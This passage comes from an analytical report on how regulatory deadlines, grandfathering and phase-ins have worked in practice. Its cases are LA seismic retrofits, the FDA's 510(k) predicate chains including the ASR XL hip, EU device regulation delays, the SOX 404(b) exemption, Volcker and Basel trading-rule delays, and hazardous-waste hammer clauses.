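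After receiving an order, each owner had two years to submit plans, three and a half years to get a permit, and seven years to finish the work. The city sent the orders in batches during 2016 and 2017, starting with larger buildings. By early 2024, owners had completed the work on roughly 70 percent of about 12,500 buildings. The seven years had already run out for the first batch, so some of the unfinished buildings were overdue.

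Los Angeles owners strengthened most of their buildings within eight years of the first orders, while California's hospitals needed about three decades to deal with the buildings most likely to collapse. Although 80 percent of hospital buildings meet the 2030 structural standard, that figure includes hospitals originally built to the modern code, whereas almost every building on the Los Angeles list needed work.

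### Why did apartment owners comply faster?

Cost is probably the most important difference. Strengthening an apartment building typically cost $60,000 to $130,000. The work often meant adding a steel frame or stronger walls around the parking area, and tenants could usually stay in the building. A hospital has to keep treating patients while builders work around operating theatres and oxygen pipes.

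Los Angeles also lets landlords of rent-controlled flats pass half of the cost on to tenants, up to $38 a month per flat. If strengthening a 16-unit building costs $100,000, the tenants' half comes to $3,125 per flat, or about $26 a month over ten years. Hospitals have no comparable way to recover the cost, since government insurance programmes set the prices for much of the care.

Los Angeles seems to have considered cost when it set the deadlines. The same ordinance also covers older concrete buildings, which are far more expensive to strengthen, and gives their owners 25 years. Those deadlines have not arrived, so nobody yet knows whether the city can enforce an expensive mandate as well as a cheap one.

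The staged orders may have helped, because they let the city identify an inactive owner after two years instead of seven. But stages cannot explain the whole difference, because hospitals have had to file compliance plans since 2001 and the state still extended their deadlines several times. Public notices have limits too. HCAI's *Hospital Seismic Safety* describes a 2022 law that requires hospitals to post signs about the earthquake safety of substandard buildings, but owners had complied at only about seven in ten of the buildings that needed a sign.

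The threat of enforcement was also more believable in Los Angeles. An owner who ignores an order commits a misdemeanour, and the city can prosecute one landlord without much effect on anyone else. If California closed a hospital for missing the deadline, patients would lose care immediately, while the earthquake might not come for decades. Hospitals know the state is unlikely to close them, much as carmakers in the 1970s knew that the government was unlikely to stop them selling cars.

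The 2024 law adds milder penalties that the state could more plausibly use. A hospital that gets a delay must agree to ten critical milestones, according to HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline* (2025). Missing one costs the hospital $5,000 a day, and it can't get permits for most other building work until it catches up.

The fine comes to about $1.8 million a year. At 5 percent interest, a hospital that delays a $20 million project for a year saves about $1 million, so the fine makes delay unprofitable. Delaying a $92 million project saves $4.6 million, which is more than the fine. The fine is therefore large enough for the small hospitals that make up most of the applicants, but the state will need a larger one if it ever gives large hospitals more time.

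## How did exempting old medical devices let new ones in?

A new medical device could share the exemption for old devices if it was similar enough to one of them, whereas new American power plants could not share the exemption for old plants. Congress meant the device arrangement to be temporary, but it became the main route to market for devices that get any government review.

Before 1976, the FDA already had to approve new drugs for sale, but it had no such power over medical devices. The US Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) describes why Congress changed this. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, had caused many serious infections and a few deaths, and there were also worries about pacemakers and artificial heart valves.

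The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the least risky devices, such as tongue depressors, class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered bone drills, and class III covers the riskiest, such as pacemakers. A company with a new class III device would need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

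Congress made two exceptions to premarket approval. Devices on sale before 28 May 1976 could stay on the market until the FDA reviewed their type, because withdrawing them all in the meantime was not realistic. A new device could skip premarket approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to an old one. Under section 510(k) of the law, its maker had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling it and compare it with a predicate device, one already legally on the market.

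Without the second exception, the makers of old devices would have had the market to themselves while their rivals waited for approval, and little reason to improve their own products. By including it, Congress avoided much of the new source bias that kept old coal boilers running. But most of the old devices had never had a safety review, and new devices could now enter the market by comparison with them.

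The two routes differ greatly in cost, according to the Supreme Court and GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009):

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Clinical data | Usually none | Usually required |
| Average FDA review, 1980s | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Average cost to the FDA, 2005 | $18,200 | $870,000 |
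| Standard fee, 2009 | $3,693 | $200,725 |
| FDA's target, 2009 | 90% decided within 90 days | 60% decided within 180 days |

### How did a temporary route become the main one?

Congress intended the 510(k) route as a "short-term expedient", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The FDA would classify the devices already in use and then review the class III types. Once it required premarket approval for a type, new devices of that type could no longer use the 510(k) route.

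The reviews took far more work than Congress had expected, and the FDA was short of staff. Meanwhile, companies introduced roughly 1,100 class III devices between 1976 and 1983, nearly 1,000 of them as equivalents of older ones. In 1990 the share was still 80 percent.

That year Congress passed a law giving the FDA until December 1995 to decide whether each remaining class III type should stay in that class or move to a lower one. The agency then had to set a schedule for requiring premarket approval for the types that stayed, but the law set no deadline for finishing. The law also let companies use devices cleared after 1976 as predicates, so a new device no longer had to be compared directly with an old one.

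In 1994 the FDA published a plan covering 117 device types. The agency judged that 15 of them presented an unreasonably high risk and intended to propose rules for those by 1996, but the plan had no completion dates.

GAO's 2009 review found that between fiscal years 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through the 510(k) route, covering 24 device types. About two-thirds of the submissions were for implants, life-sustaining devices or others that posed a significant risk, compared with a quarter of class II submissions. Thirty-nine of the 228 were for types that the FDA had called unreasonably risky in 1994. By October 2008 the agency had moved four of the 24 types to a lower class, and the other 20 could still use the route. FDA officials told GAO they were committed to dealing with those 20 but gave no date.

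The backlog of class III types accounted for only a small share of clearances through the 510(k) route. In the same five years, the FDA cleared 11,935 submissions for class I and II devices, for which Congress had always intended a lighter review. Of the roughly 50,000 devices that manufacturers listed with the agency, 67 percent needed no review before sale, 31 percent came through the 510(k) route and 1 percent had premarket approval.

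### How far can a chain of predicates stretch?

An FDA reviewer first checks whether the new device has the same intended use as its predicate. If it doesn't, it fails. The reviewer then checks whether any differences in technology raise new types of safety or effectiveness questions. If they don't, descriptions or test results must still support the claim of equivalence. GAO estimated that about 95 percent of the class II and III submissions that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007 passed.

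Each comparison covers only one step from an older device to a newer one. GAO pointed out that a device submitted in 2008 could be compared to the 20th version of something sold before 1976. Suppose 3 percent of the original devices fail within five years, and each new version raises the rate by a twentieth. The first step, from 3 to 3.15 percent, adds three failures among 2,000 patients, and a company that has run no clinical study will not notice it. After 20 steps the rate is 8 percent. Devices can also become safer over successive versions, but the comparison alone doesn't show which is happening. Laws on AI face a related difficulty when a developer builds a new model from an old one.

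*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 183 later products back to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. It also examined the published evidence for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two predated the law, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the summaries for the other three contained no clinical data. The companies may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, but outsiders could not check.

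### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known chain is that of the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy. In metal-on-metal hips, a metal ball turns in a metal cup, and the hips can shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue. They were class III devices.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. DePuy's application named seven predicates, according to a copy of the file published by Innolitics. One was an earlier ASR cup, which the FDA had cleared as equivalent to devices from before 1976 (FDA, 2005). Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's chain of predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

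The chain of predicates ended with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients with them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. The law still allowed companies to use such devices as predicates. Even a device recalled for safety reasons remained a valid predicate unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it.

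The chain also combined features from different devices. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the hip's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each resembled a feature of an earlier product, but no earlier hip had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". This is more serious than slow drift because parts that work well separately may not work well together.

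In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were replacing the artificial hip at a high rate. DePuy withdrew it there in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the hip worldwide.

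Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the difference was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. That is plausible, but it depends on how long the trial ran. A trial with 200 patients in each group and five years of follow-up would probably have recorded about 26 repeat operations with the ASR XL and 6 with ordinary hips, a difference that would be hard to miss. A nine-month trial of the same size would have had far fewer repeat operations to compare and might not have detected a difference.

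The FDA's delay also mattered. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) reports that an expert panel advised the agency in August 2001 to keep metal-on-metal hips in class III. If the FDA had then promptly required premarket approval, DePuy would have had to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness for both the 2005 cup and the 2008 hip. Instead, the agency proposed the requirement in 2013 and finalized it in February 2016, giving manufacturers 90 days to apply or stop selling. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that no approved metal-on-metal total hip is now on sale in the United States, although two related "resurfacing" devices are.

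### Do bad predicates lead to bad devices?

One hip could be an unlucky case, so researchers have looked for the same pattern across thousands of devices.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the FDA's most serious kind and means that a device could well injure or kill someone. (Device risk classes run the other way, with Class I the lowest risk.) The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those, or 44 percent, had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices without them.

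*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and also counted Class II recalls, which are less serious. Companies recalled 11.4 percent of the devices. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher if a device's predicates had three or more recalls under way at the time.

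Both results support the idea that faults pass from one device to the next, but they may also reflect that some kinds of device are riskier than others. A new infusion pump usually has an older infusion pump as its predicate, and both may be recalled simply because pumps are complicated. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Predicates with several current recalls are also rare. Only 0.8 percent of the devices in the larger study, or about 280, had predicates with three or more. The extra 9.3 percentage points in their recall rate account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. A ban on such predicates would be easy to justify, but it would prevent very few recalls.

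Everhart and colleagues also found that devices had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older, which counts against the view that the main problem with predicates is their age. The reason may be that doctors have had more time to discover the faults in older designs. However, the study measured the age of the predicates that each company cited, not the length of the chain behind them.

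### Quick, cheap and mostly safe?

Manufacturers' associations told GAO that the 510(k) review is rigorous and lets the FDA ask for whatever information it needs. Its defenders can also cite recall figures. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, estimated that a device cleared through 510(k) had a 12.6 percent chance of a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0 percent for a device with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, July 2026) reported Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices.

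These figures suggest that most cleared devices cause no serious trouble and that full approval does not guarantee safety. They do not show that the lighter review works better, because devices with premarket approval are mostly in class III and would be expected to go wrong more often. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, of which 35 percent later had serious recalls. The main trials behind them had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

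*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* summarises an analysis, sometimes cited by critics, of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. Eighty of them, or 71 percent, were for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. But the route supplied about 97 percent of the devices that had any review, so its share of the recalls was lower than its share of reviewed devices. Thirteen of the 80 recalled devices, or 16 percent, belonged to class III, although by GAO's count class III devices made up only about 2 percent of clearances in roughly the same period. The case for stricter review is therefore much stronger for the class III backlog than for the route as a whole.

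Recall figures also miss faults that nobody reports or investigates. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which only 17.5 percent had any published research. DePuy did not mention safety when it first explained why it was withdrawing its hip implant.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process in 2011 at the FDA's request. It concluded that the process could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device, and recommended replacing it for class II devices. But it did not think there was a public-health crisis, and it considered long use in hospitals some evidence that the old devices were acceptable. It also found that nobody had the information to tell whether the process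 helped or hindered innovation. It wanted the FDA to collect better data before Congress designed a replacement, which seems reasonable given how little anyone knew.

Patients can still sue the makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route. In *Lohr*, a woman whose pacemaker had failed sued its maker, and the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not block her claims, since the FDA had not set requirements for that particular device. In 2008 the Court held that premarket approval does block many such claims. A company that takes the cheaper 510(k) route therefore remains more exposed to lawsuits. That gives it a reason to test its product even when the FDA does not require it to, though DePuy faced the same risk and sold its hip implant without a clinical trial.

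After GAO's 2009 report, the FDA started work on the remaining 26 class III types. It aimed to finish by mid-2015 but, as GAO later recorded, did not complete the last of them until December 2019, 43 years after the original law and 24 years after the 1995 deadline. Class II devices still enter the market by comparison with predicates.

### Europe's moving dates

The European Union instead gave manufacturers a deadline to show that products already on sale met its new, stricter rules. It adopted these rules in 2017 as the Medical Device Regulation and a companion regulation for diagnostic tests. In Europe, independent organisations called notified bodies, not a government agency, certify most devices. These bodies had to qualify again under the new regulations before they could certify anything.

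The EU has since moved most of the dates, some of them twice:

| What had to happen | Original date | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation begins to apply | May 2020 | May 2021 (changed in 2020) |
| High-risk devices and most implants with old certificates need new ones | May 2024 | December 2027 (changed in 2023) |
| Other devices with old certificates need new ones | May 2024 | December 2028 (2023) |
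| Low-risk devices that never needed a certificate but now do | May 2020 | May 2024 (2019), December 2028 (2023) |
| Diagnostic regulation begins to apply | May 2022 | Unchanged |
| Tests with old certificates need new ones | May 2024 | May 2025 (2022), December 2027 (2024) |
| Highest-risk tests that never needed a certificate | May 2022 | May 2025 (2022), December 2027 (2024) |
| High-risk tests that never needed one | May 2022 | May 2026 (2022), December 2028 (2024) |
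| Moderate-risk and sterile tests that never needed one | May 2022 | May 2027 (2022), December 2029 (2024) |

The 2020 change came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The law firm A&O Shearman attributes the repeated extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity, and says in *Medical devices* that the extra time has still not been enough. Similarly, the EU has delayed some AI rules because technical standards were not ready.

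Another fear was that hospitals would lose access to devices. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports continuing delays in certification and concern about the effect on patients as manufacturers withdrew products. The original deadlines were very hard to enforce because removing every uncertified device would have harmed the people the rules were supposed to protect.

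Reviewers were the bottleneck in both Europe and the United States, but the American exemption had no end date, so it continued for decades unless the FDA acted. The European exemptions had end dates, and each extension required a new law with a new date. If the current dates hold, the last European exemption will end about twelve and a half years after the regulations were adopted.

### Did the extensions reward waiting?

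A shortage of reviewers can hide how many companies put the work off. Suppose 10,000 devices need certification within four years, and notified bodies can certify 2,000 a year. If every manufacturer applies immediately, 8,000 devices are certified in time and 2,000 are not, through no fault of their makers. If they all wait two years, only 4,000 are certified. Legislators then see 6,000 devices about to leave the market and grant an extension, although 4,000 of those would have been certified if their makers had not waited.

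The 2023 extension partly addressed this. To use it, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. A company that did nothing got no extra time, but one that put off applying until early 2024 got the same new deadline as one that had been in the queue for years.

Companies that had already certified their devices under the new regulation did worse than those that had waited. New certificates last at most five years, so one issued in June 2021 ran out by June 2026. A rival with an old certificate for a similar high-risk device could keep selling until December 2027 without having passed the new review, and could put off paying for certification. The court in the car emissions case worried about the same advantage for laggards.

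Preparing early had some advantages. A device that relied on the extension could not change significantly in its design or purpose. This modification trigger was much like the one for old power plants. Companies with new certificates could seek approval for improved versions and were safe if the extension never came. Still, the extensions favoured late companies over early ones, though it is much less clear how many had waited on purpose. Application dates would help to settle this, since a company that applied in 2020 and was still waiting in 2024 had not held off in the hope of an extension.

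The next revision could give companies that waited a further advantage over those that complied early. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying both regulations, after an evaluation that began in 2024, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* says the proposal would put some products, notably software and reusable surgical instruments, in lower risk classes, which would reduce the notified bodies' role in some cases. A software company that waited might then never need the fuller review that others had already paid for and could not get refunded.

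The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the proposal (European Parliament, 2025). It was still before Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). That month, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) said that adoption was expected by the summer.

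## What happens when financial rules are phased in or postponed?

Postponed financial rules sometimes take effect late, sometimes in a weaker form, and sometimes never. The United States postponed an audit requirement for small companies six times and then exempted them permanently. The Volcker rule required American banks to give up investments in certain funds, but allowed up to eight extra years for the investments that were hardest to sell. The latest international rules on banks' trading risks are years late, and regulators have softened them during the delay.

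### The audit that small companies never faced

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to report on that assessment, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019).

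The SEC gave companies more time to comply if their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, was below $75 million. It had good reason to, because much of the cost of complying is fixed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). A $500,000 audit, for example, would cost a $1 billion company 0.05 percent of its value but a $50 million company 1 percent.

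The SEC (2008) was by then on its fifth postponement:

| Decision | Audit required for financial years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| June 2003 (original rule) | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |
| July 2010 (Congress) | Never |

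In October 2009 the SEC was still waiting for a staff study and for small companies to prepare. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, promised that "there will be no further Commission extensions", according to Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers*. The SEC kept that promise, but Congress was already considering a permanent exemption. The head of the Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' group, hoped the June deadline would arrive before the Senate debated the bill, The Accountant reported. The deadline arrived, but Congress granted the exemption in July, before most small companies had finished a financial year that the rule covered. Small companies still have to do the managers' assessment, according to Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers*.

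### Did companies stay small to avoid the audit?

This exemption depends on a company's size rather than its age, so it is not grandfathering. It gives companies no reason to keep old equipment, but it does give them a reason to stay below $75 million.

Dharmapala (2023) looked for signs of this in companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. If the threshold made no difference, the number of companies should change smoothly as public float rises, with no cluster just below $75 million. No cluster was detectable before the 2002 Act, but a substantial one appeared afterwards. Earlier estimates by the same method implied that companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million, or 2 percent. That would be consistent with a total compliance cost of $4 million to $6 million per company over the years.

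Companies had several ways to keep their float down. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These companies also disclosed more bad news, which tends to lower the share price.

Another way is to borrow instead of issuing shares, which would add to the float. A study of 1,095 small companies, described in CPA Practice Advisor (2020), compared those with floats between $50 million and $75 million to those just above the threshold. Before the Act, the two groups were about equally likely to issue shares. Afterwards, the companies below the threshold relied more on debt. Weber, one of the researchers, warned that the extra debt could leave them in trouble in a downturn such as the pandemic.

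The study by Gao and colleagues covers years when the exemption was officially temporary. Companies were already cutting investment to keep it, which makes sense only if they thought it might last. A postponement can therefore have some of the same effects as a permanent exemption. Still, the distortion was probably small for the economy as a whole, since it affected only companies near the threshold and a 2 percent reduction in float is modest. None of these studies measures how much investors lost because small companies went without the audit, so they cannot show whether the exemption was a mistake.

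In 2020 the SEC extended the audit exemption to many companies with annual revenue below $100 million and floats of up to $700 million. Supporters of the audit consider it a critical protection for investors, according to *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies* (2020), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In May 2026 the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposed requiring the audit only for the largest category of companies. The proposal drew more than 160 comments, and Schneider Downs reports that many commenters supported simpler categories but disagreed about how far to widen the exemption.

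### Eight more years to sell a fund

The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, generally bars banks from trading for their own profit and from investing in private funds such as hedge funds. The deadline for existing investments moved several times:

| Announced | New deadline | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (original law) | 21 July 2014 | All banned trading and fund investments |
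| December 2013 | 21 July 2015 | The same |
| December 2014 | 21 July 2016 | Fund investments made before 31 December 2013 |
| July 2016 | 21 July 2017 | The same |
| December 2016 | Up to July 2022 | Illiquid funds, if the bank applied |

The first extension was hard to avoid. Like many Dodd-Frank rules, the detailed rule was late. Regulators finished it in December 2013, only seven months before banks had to comply. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, extended the deadline that same month (Morgan Lewis, 2016).

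The later extensions had a different purpose. The Federal Reserve (2016) said it wanted banks to sell in an orderly way without disrupting markets. Suppose ten banks each own a stake in a private equity fund, and each stake will pay out $100 million over the next five years. If all ten banks must sell by July, the few buyers know it and may offer only $70 million per stake. At that price, the banks would lose a total of $300 million to the buyers. The low prices could also force other owners to mark down similar investments. With five more years, the banks can keep their stakes and collect the payouts.

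Banks could exit some investments sooner. Goldman Sachs began withdrawing money from its hedge funds in 2012, two years before the original deadline. Investors can usually leave a hedge fund within months, whereas money in a private equity fund may be tied up for a decade. Goldman kept many of its private equity investments and obtained an extension to July 2022 for illiquid funds. Goldman's record suggests that banks used the time to sell the easy investments first, but one bank cannot show how common this was. Banks also had a reason to describe profitable funds as hard to sell, because illiquid funds could qualify for an extension.

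The extensions were limited in scope and length. After 2015 they covered only investments made before the end of 2013, so a bank could not get extra time for funds it bought later. The law also allowed the Federal Reserve only three general one-year extensions, plus up to five years for illiquid funds, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Details Extensions of Volcker Deadline for Illiquid Funds* (2016). The general extensions ended on schedule in July 2017 (Milbank, *A Shift into Neutral*, 2017). The Federal Reserve (2014) had said in December 2014 that it intended to extend the deadline to 2017, so banks knew well in advance how much time they had.

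### Why capital rules take years to phase in

A bank's capital, which can absorb losses, is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agrees on international minimum standards for capital, which each country then has to put into law.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee raised the main requirement in steps. As a share of its assets, weighted by risk, a bank needed this much of the highest-quality capital at the start of each year:

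| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.125% | 5.75% | 6.375% | 7.0% |

A bank with $50 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 5 percent. To reach 7 percent immediately, it would have to raise $20 billion from investors or shrink its assets to about $714 billion. In a crisis, raising that much may be impossible, and shrinking means selling assets or refusing loans when that would hurt the economy most. But if the bank keeps $5 billion of profit a year, it reaches 7 percent in four years without doing either.

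Banks moved faster than the gradual schedule required. By mid-2015, all of the roughly 100 large international banks that the Basel Committee monitored met the full 2019 requirement, including the surcharges for the biggest ones. One reason was that investors compared banks by their capital ratios under the final rule, so a bank that met only the current year's requirement looked weak. Investors could make this comparison because the final requirement was fixed and public. Regulators' stress tests also pushed banks to hold more capital, and it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the tests and how much from investors.

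Regulators can also delay the start of a phase-in without moving its end date. The UK is introducing an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. The requirement must eventually be at least 72.5 percent of what the regulator's standard formula gives. The UK postponed the start to January 2027 but still plans to reach the full 72.5 percent in 2030, the date given in PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1*. Banks will therefore have fewer steps, but no extra time to reach the final level.

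### How one delay justified the next

Regulators have introduced the rules on trading risks in a much less orderly way. In 2008, banks did not have enough capital to cover losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they traded. The Basel Committee made quick interim changes in 2009 and then wrote a fuller set of rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it completed in 2019. Banks can calculate the capital they need with a standard formula or, with permission, their own internal models.

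| | Earlier start dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | January 2022, then January 2023 | Date passed |
| EU | January 2025, then January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with relief from capital increases until the end of 2029 |
| UK | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 for the standard formula, 1 January 2028 for internal models |
| US | July 2025 in a 2023 draft | No start date |

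The Basel Committee's own one-year delay was a response to Covid-19. The EU's delays had another cause. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that in June 2024 the United States had neither adopted the rules nor made clear when it would. The Commission moved the date to 2026. In January 2025 the UK postponed its whole package of new Basel rules by a year, and the PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about other countries and to competitiveness. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.)

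In June 2025 the European Commission postponed its trading rules to 2027, citing the lack of progress in other jurisdictions. A month later the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed delaying its rules on internal models to 2028. Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028* shows that the EU's latest delay was part of the background to the PRA's proposal, although IFR (2025) attributed the decision to the American delay.

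The US delay was not clearly a response to delays elsewhere. Its causes were mostly domestic, since American banks had campaigned hard against the 2023 draft. That draft would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 percent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) and other agencies proposed a new version that they expected to reduce total capital in the banking system modestly. The three estimates cover different groups of banks and different packages of rules, but the proposed requirements clearly became looser as the delay went on. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she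 expected a final vote that month.

### A coordination problem

If a bank in Frankfurt must hold more capital than a bank in New York to sell the same derivative, customers may move to New York, and the risk moves with them. European regulators would then have put their own banks at a disadvantage without making global banking much safer. Regulators may therefore prefer to delay a rule even if they think it is good. Governments have similar worries about AI rules.

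The numbers below are invented to show how this works. They give the benefit to one regulator from each combination of choices:

| | The other applies the rule | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Wait | 2 | 1 |

Both regulators do best if both apply the rule. But suppose one regulator thinks the other will apply it with probability *p*. Applying the rule is worth 3*p* on average, and waiting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so applying is better only if *p* is above one half. When one regulator delays, the other lowers its estimate of *p*. If that estimate falls below one half, the second regulator delays too, and the first can then cite that delay as a reason to delay again.

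In this version, one regulator can persuade the other to go ahead by setting a credible date. If waiting alone were worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the waiting country's banks would win so much business, each regulator would wait whatever the other did, and a credible date would not change that.

The evidence suggests that delays in one country put real but limited pressure on others to delay. Canada and Japan applied the trading rules without waiting for the United States. The EU applied the rest of the new Basel rules in January 2025 and postponed only those on trading, where customers can most easily switch to a foreign bank. The PRA also refused a wider delay. Banks with permission to use internal models had asked to also keep the old standard formula for positions outside those models, but the PRA said this would distort competition, because the banks with the largest trading risks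 would stay on outdated rules while others moved to the new ones.

Delay also made the rules harder to apply. Under the new rules, a bank needs extra capital for any risk that it cannot model from enough real market prices. Data companies could help by pooling prices, but the European Commission found that few such services existed, partly because so few banks had adopted the new models. The extra capital charge was therefore larger than expected, which gave the Commission a further reason to relax the requirement. The American proposal had no start date, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for preparations without a date.

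### Starting on time without the extra capital

By 2026 the Commission could no longer postpone the trading rules, because EU law let it do so for two years at most. The industry body ISDA still asked for more time, but wanted banks that were ready to be allowed to start applying the rules. The Commission kept the 2027 date but used a separate power to change the rules temporarily, for up to three years. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended to six.

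Its main change is a multiplier that cancels any increase in a bank's capital requirement for trading. If a bank needed €100 million under the old rules and would need €125 million under the new ones, it can multiply the new figure by 0.8 and need €100 million again. A bank whose requirement falls from €100 million to €90 million doesn't have to use the multiplier, so the two banks together need €190 million instead of €200 million. The new rules will be in force from January 2027, but until the end of 2029 they can lower a bank's requirement but not raise it.

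The banks will at least be using the new calculations, which should help supervisors find problems before the full requirement takes effect. But it may never take effect. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that work would begin later in 2026 on permanent changes to keep European banks competitive with American ones. In June the Bank of England also opened a consultation on its internal-model rules, which it had delayed partly to compare them with those of other trading centres.

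Countries that applied the rules earlier now face pressure to loosen them. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the rules, think their regulators could still adopt the softer American version.

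## What makes a deadline hold?

The deadlines for American cars and California hospitals moved partly because the penalty for missing them, a shutdown, was too severe to use. Congress has also tried making delay hurt the industry waiting for a rule, retiring old equipment gradually, and charging late firms a fee while letting them keep selling. Many of the deadlines set in these ways held, although some led to hasty rules or made owners scrap useful equipment.

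### A ban that starts if the regulator is late

A hammer clause imposes a strict default rule automatically if a regulator misses its deadline. In 1984 Congress used one to make companies treat hazardous waste before burying it. The EPA had to set a treatment standard for each waste, and waste that met its standard could still go into the ground. The EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) explains what would happen to waste without a standard:

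| Wastes | EPA's deadline | If the EPA missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the list | August 1988 | Landfills and waste ponds could take the waste only if they had strong safeguards against leaks and its producer certified that no treatment was practical |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same |
| All the rest | 8 May 1990 | A ban on all land disposal, including any waste still without a standard from the first two thirds |
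| Wastes added to the list after 1984 | Six months after listing | Nothing |

A company could avoid the 1990 ban by showing that its waste would not leak from the site for as long as the waste stayed hazardous. The EPA could also delay the ban by up to two years where treatment capacity was too low.

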